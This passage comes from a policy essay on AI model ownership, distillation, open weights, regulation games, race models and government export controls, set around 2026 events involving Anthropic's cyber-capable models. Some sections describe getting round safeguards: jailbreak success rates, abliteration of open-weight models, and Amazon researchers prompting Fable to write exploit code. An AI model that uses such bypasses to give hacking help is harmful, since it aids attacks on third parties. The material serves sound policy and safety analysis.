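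Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, though. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations said companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" for a while by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

Anthropic then widened access in stages. On June 9 it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with filters that divert hacking-related requests from the model. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the filters were deliberately cautious and might also divert legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). OpenAI was already vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for people who help secure open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it moved the Glasswing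 partners into the top tier of its verification program.

No application builder could have done any of this. A security company that rented Mythos Preview could have restricted its own customers, but a competitor renting the same model could have sold the same abilities to anyone.

### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe its model as alarmingly capable. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access, and once the free credits were used up, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about six times the price of Opus 5.5.

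Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had combined: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, the code that turns a known flaw into a working attack.

For exploits, the evidence supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who argued that the two models were equal often relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement, mainly in attacks that take many steps.

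The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had up to $100 million to spend on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic presented. In curl, which has been checked very heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

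Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview improved the search for flaws mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which ones matter. Epoch AI concludes that a general release would probably have forced companies to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. That seems reason enough to delay the release, even though the announcement may have oversold half of the improvement.

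### How long the delay lasted

In mid-July, about 14 weeks after the Mythos announcement, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights later that month. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

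Kimi K3 was still much worse at the skill that had worried Anthropic most. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that let it run its own code on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20.

If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, withholding a model gives defenders a head start of roughly half a year. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, so that head start is useful, but an owner would have to do this again with each new generation of models.

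### What copying does to the owner's control

A rival that distills a model holds the copy's weights, so the original owner can't filter the copy's traffic, ban its users or withdraw it.

When a company copies a model by training on its answers, the owner's filters don't transfer, because they are separate from the model. Trained refusals transfer only if the company trains on them, and a company that wants a good coding model has good reason to discard them along with other answers it can't use. Skills transfer more easily, and in Anthropic's distillation experiments these included dangerous skills in biology and hacking.

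Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a distilled model's refusals with its teacher's. The closest evidence comes from government tests of models made by companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude.

With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models in the NIST comparison answered 8%. Even with a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most obviously malicious requests for hacking help, but it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It also refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that required it to write exploits step by step as an agent. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

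These tests show that the safeguards are weak, but not why. The three companies may have lost Claude's safeguards in copying, or they may simply have spent less on safety training. GLM-5.2's results also suggest that a developer can add its own refusals.

Supporters of open-weight models have some good replies. Publishing weights doesn't by itself make a model easy to jailbreak. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American group in the DeepSeek comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model more freely. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but to measure the American models' full abilities it needed special versions with the owners' filters switched off. And if AISLE is right about small open-weight models, they can help the many defenders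 who weren't among Glasswing's 200 partners.

None of this answers CAISI's main objection that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. One method, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts, so its results are a lower bound on what a determined person could get the model to do. Publishing weights is justified only if the benefits outweigh this risk, which grows as open-weight models get better at hacking.

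### How a weak rule can lower safety

If owners and builders control different things, lawmakers must decide which of them should have legal duties. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) treat the question as a game between a developer that makes a general model and a specialist that adapts it.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
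2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer raises the model's safety from zero to some level b, at a cost of b².
4. The specialist raises it further, to s, at a cost of (s − b)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to s, and the firms divide it.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. With an equal split, the developer's profit is s/2 − b² and the specialist's is s/2 − (s − b)². The formulas give these results:

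| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

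Without rules, each firm adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Requiring the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.49 makes it less safe, even though the product would reach 0.50 without the rule. The developer knows the specialist must meet the minimum regardless, so it stops spending on safety. A minimum of 0.38 makes the product about a quarter less safe than having no rule.

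With an equal split, this happens whenever the minimum for the specialist is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer earns more by ignoring the rule. A minimum above 0.50 can't lower safety because the specialist has to exceed the old level. The paper also lets the firms renegotiate the split. In its example with a minimum of 0.49, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue, the specialist just breaks even, and safety is still 0.49.

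Rules for both firms do much better, doubling safety to 1 and raising each firm's profit from 0.188 to 0.25. The firms couldn't reach this result with a promise alone. If the developer had already added 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement. A rule that binds both firms removes the temptation to add less, which could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

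Laufer's group proves that if costs rise with the square of effort, some weak rule on the specialist backfires for any split that gives both firms a share. Simulations that added performance as a second attribute showed the same pattern. But the result also depends on other assumptions, which fit some AI risks better than others.

The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with it. This is reasonable for a contract-review tool, where safety means fewer mistakes, but it describes hacking badly because the victims aren't the customers. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would provide any without a rule, and even a weak rule couldn't make things worse.

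In the game, the specialist can also make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A real builder can fill some gaps with filters and approval steps, but it can't repair a model that obeys hidden commands. If the specialist couldn't fill the gap at any price, the developer would have to meet the minimum itself or lose the sale, and the backfiring would disappear. The game has only one developer, and competition would probably weaken the effect too, because a builder that can change models in a few weeks doesn't have to accept one whose maker has stopped working on safety.

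### Rules that change prices

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies policies meant to help consumers. Its model doesn't include safety duties, but it also shows how a rule for builders can affect the whole chain. One provider sells to two competing firms, such as two makers of legal assistants. The provider sets a price for fine-tuning and a price for each use. The firms then decide how much of their own data to train on, which improves their products, and finally set their prices. Customers buy more if a product is better or cheaper, and some switch to whichever firm offers the better deal.

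Policies that sharpen price competition, such as requiring firms to show full prices, help consumers only if computing or preparing data is expensive. Subsidies for computing are worth their cost only if both are cheap. Policies that help customers compare quality always help consumers, but they lower the two firms' profits and raise the provider's. (One passage of the paper swaps the high-cost and low-cost cases, but the abstract and the formal results agree.)

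The first result is surprising because price competition normally helps buyers. An invented example using the paper's formulas shows how it happens. For simplicity, the example keeps the provider's prices fixed at 0.5 per use and 0.2 per unit of training data, and starts from a base quality of 1.

| Cost of preparing data | Price competition | Quality | Price | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
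| Low (0.4) | none | 2.83 | 2.17 | 2.78 |
| Low (0.4) | strong | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| High (1.0) | none | 1.37 | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| High (1.0) | strong | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.29 |

Competition lowers the price whether data is cheap or expensive to prepare, but it also leaves each firm with less to gain from a better product. If data is cheap, firms that had been training a lot cut back sharply, and customers lose more from the drop in quality than they save. If it is expensive, the firms weren't training much to begin with, so the lower price matters more. In the full model, the provider responds by cutting its fine-tuning price, which offsets part of the loss.

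If safety is part of quality, a policy that pushes prices down could also reduce what builders spend on safety, while publishing test results like CAISI's would encourage them to spend more. Both conclusions depend on customers being able to see differences in safety, and the paper notes that they find it hard to judge how often an AI product makes things up. The paper also assumes a single provider with no rivals or open-weight alternatives, and leaves out harm to anyone other than the customer.

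The two papers give lawmakers a reason to be careful about regulating builders alone. Lawmakers could use the list of controls to divide duties between builders and owners. Only the owner can test a model before release, train out dangerous behavior or notice one person using many accounts. The builder decides which tools the model can use and when a person has to approve its actions, and the owner may know nothing about either.

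Open-weight models make this division harder because the owner can do very little after publishing the weights, so any duty on the owner has to apply before then. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither institute had the power to make Moonshot delay the release.

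## Would fewer model owners make AI safer?

The US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 by sending it a single letter, six weeks before the two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3. Governments would have more control of this kind if there were only a few model owners and they kept their weights private, but one flaw or bad decision would then affect much more of the AI that people use.

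### How concentrated is the market?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for model makers varies widely depending on which shares are used. In this table, the revenue shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, the user numbers from Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot*, and the chatbot shares from AIMultiple's *LLM market share*. A market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

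| Measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic 31.4%, OpenAI 29.0%, Google 12.1% | about 2,080 |
| Monthly users, April 2026 | Meta 25%, OpenAI 21%, Google 21% | 1,630 to 1,760 |
| Chatbots, October 2025 | ChatGPT 74%, Gemini 14% | at least 5,670 |
| Chatbots, July 2026 | ChatGPT 53%, Gemini 26.5% | at least 3,510 |

The revenue figure probably understates how much depends on OpenAI, because Microsoft, which has another 7.2%, sells many products that run on OpenAI's models. Counting all of Microsoft's share as OpenAI's would raise the index to about 2,490. Anthropic comes first by revenue but has so few users that Counterpoint doesn't list it separately. Akimitsu's index for the use of frontier models, about 1,150, is lower than any of these.

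The leaders also change places quickly. In early December 2025, companies buying AI tools for the first time split their spending about 60 to 40 between OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-March, Anthropic was taking more than 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which used customer data from the payments company Ramp. Established customers still favored OpenAI. Large companies gave it about 56% of their spending on models, according to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a16z, which is an investor in OpenAI. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

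The number of firms near the frontier matters more for safety than how they rank, and that number has grown. Meta released Muse Wonder in October. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, calls it Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Downloads of open-weight models have become less concentrated among a few developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Most of its comparisons count only downloads of models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 and have far less now. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half.

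Downloads could become more concentrated again. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek alone had 9.6%, and Longpre's group thinks that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be starting a new consolidation. Downloads are also a weak measure of influence, since a download of a small image generator counts as much as one of a model that can write exploits, and a company that downloads a model once may host it for a million people.

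### The case for few owners

Large sellers can spread the cost of training a model over more customers, and over more uses, because the same model can do many different jobs. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these savings may push the market toward greater concentration. They particularly worry about tipping, where one firm's lead keeps growing until rivals can't recover, and about model owners extending their dominance into the applications built on their models. In an earlier version from 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, they expected the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one seller can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could.

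Model ownership hasn't consolidated so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, by You and Bye's count, and a market growing that fast can pay for several expensive laboratories. Distillation and published research have also helped followers catch up. Economies of scale remain, though, and could matter more once growth slows.

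If the market did shrink to a few owners, regulators would have fewer companies to inspect. An agreement among the owners would also be easier to reach and to check, because four companies form only 6 pairs that need to trust one another, compared with 190 for twenty companies.

Profits can also pay for safety work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that sells at cost would struggle to do this. But a profitable company can pay shareholders instead, and a monopolist loses fewer customers if it neglects safety. Korinek and Vipra (2023) therefore wanted regulators to set quality standards for the most capable models, including safety standards, because competition would do less to discipline companies.

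### A race between two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the most precise argument for having few owners. It models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
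3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose that μ is 1, e is 0.5, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If five teams all choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. It loses 0.002 from the extra 1% risk of disaster in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team cuts safety. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, and the teams stop cutting when safety reaches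 0.4. The probability of disaster is then 60%.

With two teams, the gain from the same cut is still 0.005, but each team wins half the time, so the loss is also 0.005. Neither team benefits from cutting, and the risk is zero.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

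The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety until the runner-up no longer wants to undercut it, and a smaller lead forces deeper cuts. For example, a leader ahead by 0.2 settles at a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. AI developers today are probably closest to the case where capabilities are public, since they publish benchmark results and can rent one another's models.

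Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions (μ = 6), the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Reducing enmity between teams can also lower the risk, as a merger would. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk is 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are therefore as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. If two teams have an enmity of 1, meaning they regard losing as no better than a disaster, the risk is 50% when μ is 1. A race between only the United States and China could easily be like this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers, joint projects and building trust between nations.

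Having fewer owners is safer in the model partly because of what the model leaves out. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would always be perfectly safe. Real companies also cut precautions to save money or please investors. The model has a single prize, whereas a real developer that falls behind can keep selling and try again with its next AI model. Most importantly, the model assumes a working AI is equally good for the world whoever owns it, so it does not cover owners who misuse their power.

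### The case against few owners

A shared model spreads its flaws to every product built on it. Suppose every model has a 10% chance each year of developing a serious flaw. If ten models each serve a tenth of all users, an average of 10% of users will be affected in a given year, the same as if one model served everybody. But the chance that everyone is affected in the same year is 10% with one model and one in 10 billion with ten, if their flaws are independent.

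A single rich owner might reduce the 10%, and real models aren't independent, because they learn from much the same text and sometimes from each other's answers. Still, recovering from a flaw is much easier if other suppliers are working normally. Customers also need those suppliers when an owner raises prices or, as in Cursor's case, threatens to stop selling to them.

Korinek and Vipra also warn that market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their work, describes a future in which one or two providers control a large part of the economy and shape regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. That risk considerably weakens the case for few owners, because having fewer firms to regulate doesn't help if those firms write the rules.

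### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and they objected that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

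The race model supports both sides. If four of the five teams in the example stay at a safety level of 0.4 and the fifth insists on complete safety, the careful team wins only about 0.2% of the time and the risk of disaster remains almost 60%, so one team's promise to pause would do very little. But every team can make the same argument for continuing, and the 60% risk results from all of them acting on it.

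Competitors had the leverage over Anthropic here, and neither the signers nor any government could hold it to its old promise. A pause would have been easier to negotiate between only two laboratories and would have changed the outcome more, which is a point in favor of having few owners. A rule binding all the laboratories would also work, however many there were.

A unilateral pause could have effects that the model doesn't include, such as alarming the public enough to get such a rule passed. Nobody has tried one at the frontier, so there is little evidence either way.

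### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government.

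Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. The surviving designation restricts the Pentagon's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S.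 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept its restrictions and its revenue continued to grow quickly. A developer that relied on military contracts might have had to give in.

The government could damage Anthropic but couldn't make it change its terms. The market gave both sides alternatives, since Anthropic had other customers and the Pentagon could look for other suppliers. The Pentagon's alternatives also limit what Anthropic achieved, because its restrictions apply only to its own models.

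If Anthropic had been the only owner of a frontier model, its refusal would have mattered much more. But the Pentagon would also have had a much stronger reason to take control of the company, because Katsas's concern about models that shut down is more serious when there is no replacement. Having a single owner would therefore not have made it any clearer which side would win.

### Nineteen days without Fable

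Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that, under American export law, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in California. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

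The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

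Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the decision they examine hurt the company. A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic also found something to fix, and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

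The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken these commitments.

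The order did limited harm to customers because Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to build much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. *First Takes*, from the consulting firm Gartner, advised companies to list the work that depended on Fable, move some of it to approved alternatives such as GPT-5 or Gemini, and pause anything that couldn't tolerate a change in behavior. A company that had kept its own scored examples could do this fairly quickly. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year, in a market with one or two model owners, would have been far more disruptive.

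The government clearly had leverage over more than one firm. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an order. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers can volunteer models for government testing before release. This is good evidence that a state can quickly influence a few model owners, but weaker evidence that it will use that influence well, because the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

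All four companies that Patience places at the frontier are American, so the US government can cut off the rest of the world from the best models. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Customers might therefore be less exposed to a cutoff with two owners in different countries than with four in the same country.

The dispute also led Anthropic to start drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic hopes the standard will become the basis for rules across the industry. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion. That criterion is sensible, but officials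 who adopted the standard would be judging these companies by criteria the companies had written themselves.

### Does copying spread power?

The effect of copying depends on who gets the copy. If Alibaba distills Claude and keeps the weights private, a Chinese company controls the copy instead of an American one, and the public gains at most a lower price. Publishing the weights gives the public much more. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October, has 816 billion weights and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience.

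Publishing a model's weights spreads some kinds of power much more than others. Customers gain bargaining power, and Patience argues that open-weight models don't need a large market share to limit prices. But the ability to build the next model has stayed with a few companies. In the first quarter of 2026, when the best open-weight models were about four months behind, OpenAI and Anthropic still took 60% of revenue from language models, while DeepSeek took 0.2%.

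Control over open-weight models, by contrast, is completely lost. The Commerce Department's order did nothing about Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that could find the same flaws as Fable, so such orders can improve safety only until open-weight models catch up.

Copying could also change the race to build new models. When followers can copy the leader, teams become more alike, which corresponds to a smaller μ in the race model. For two teams that don't know either team's capability and have an enmity of 0.5, halving μ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 50%. But copying also makes losing less painful, because the loser can soon have something similar. If that halves enmity to 0.25, the risk returns to zero. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between companies seeking profit and governments seeking a military lead.

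The answer also depends on the risk. When a model makes mistakes that its own customers notice, a choice of suppliers helps, and easy copying keeps that choice open. When a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, competition doesn't protect the hospital, because the hospital isn't the customer. For that kind of risk, a few owners who keep their weights private are probably safer than many who publish them, if the law binds both the owners and the government. In the summer of 2026, the United States had few model owners but did not yet have such a law.
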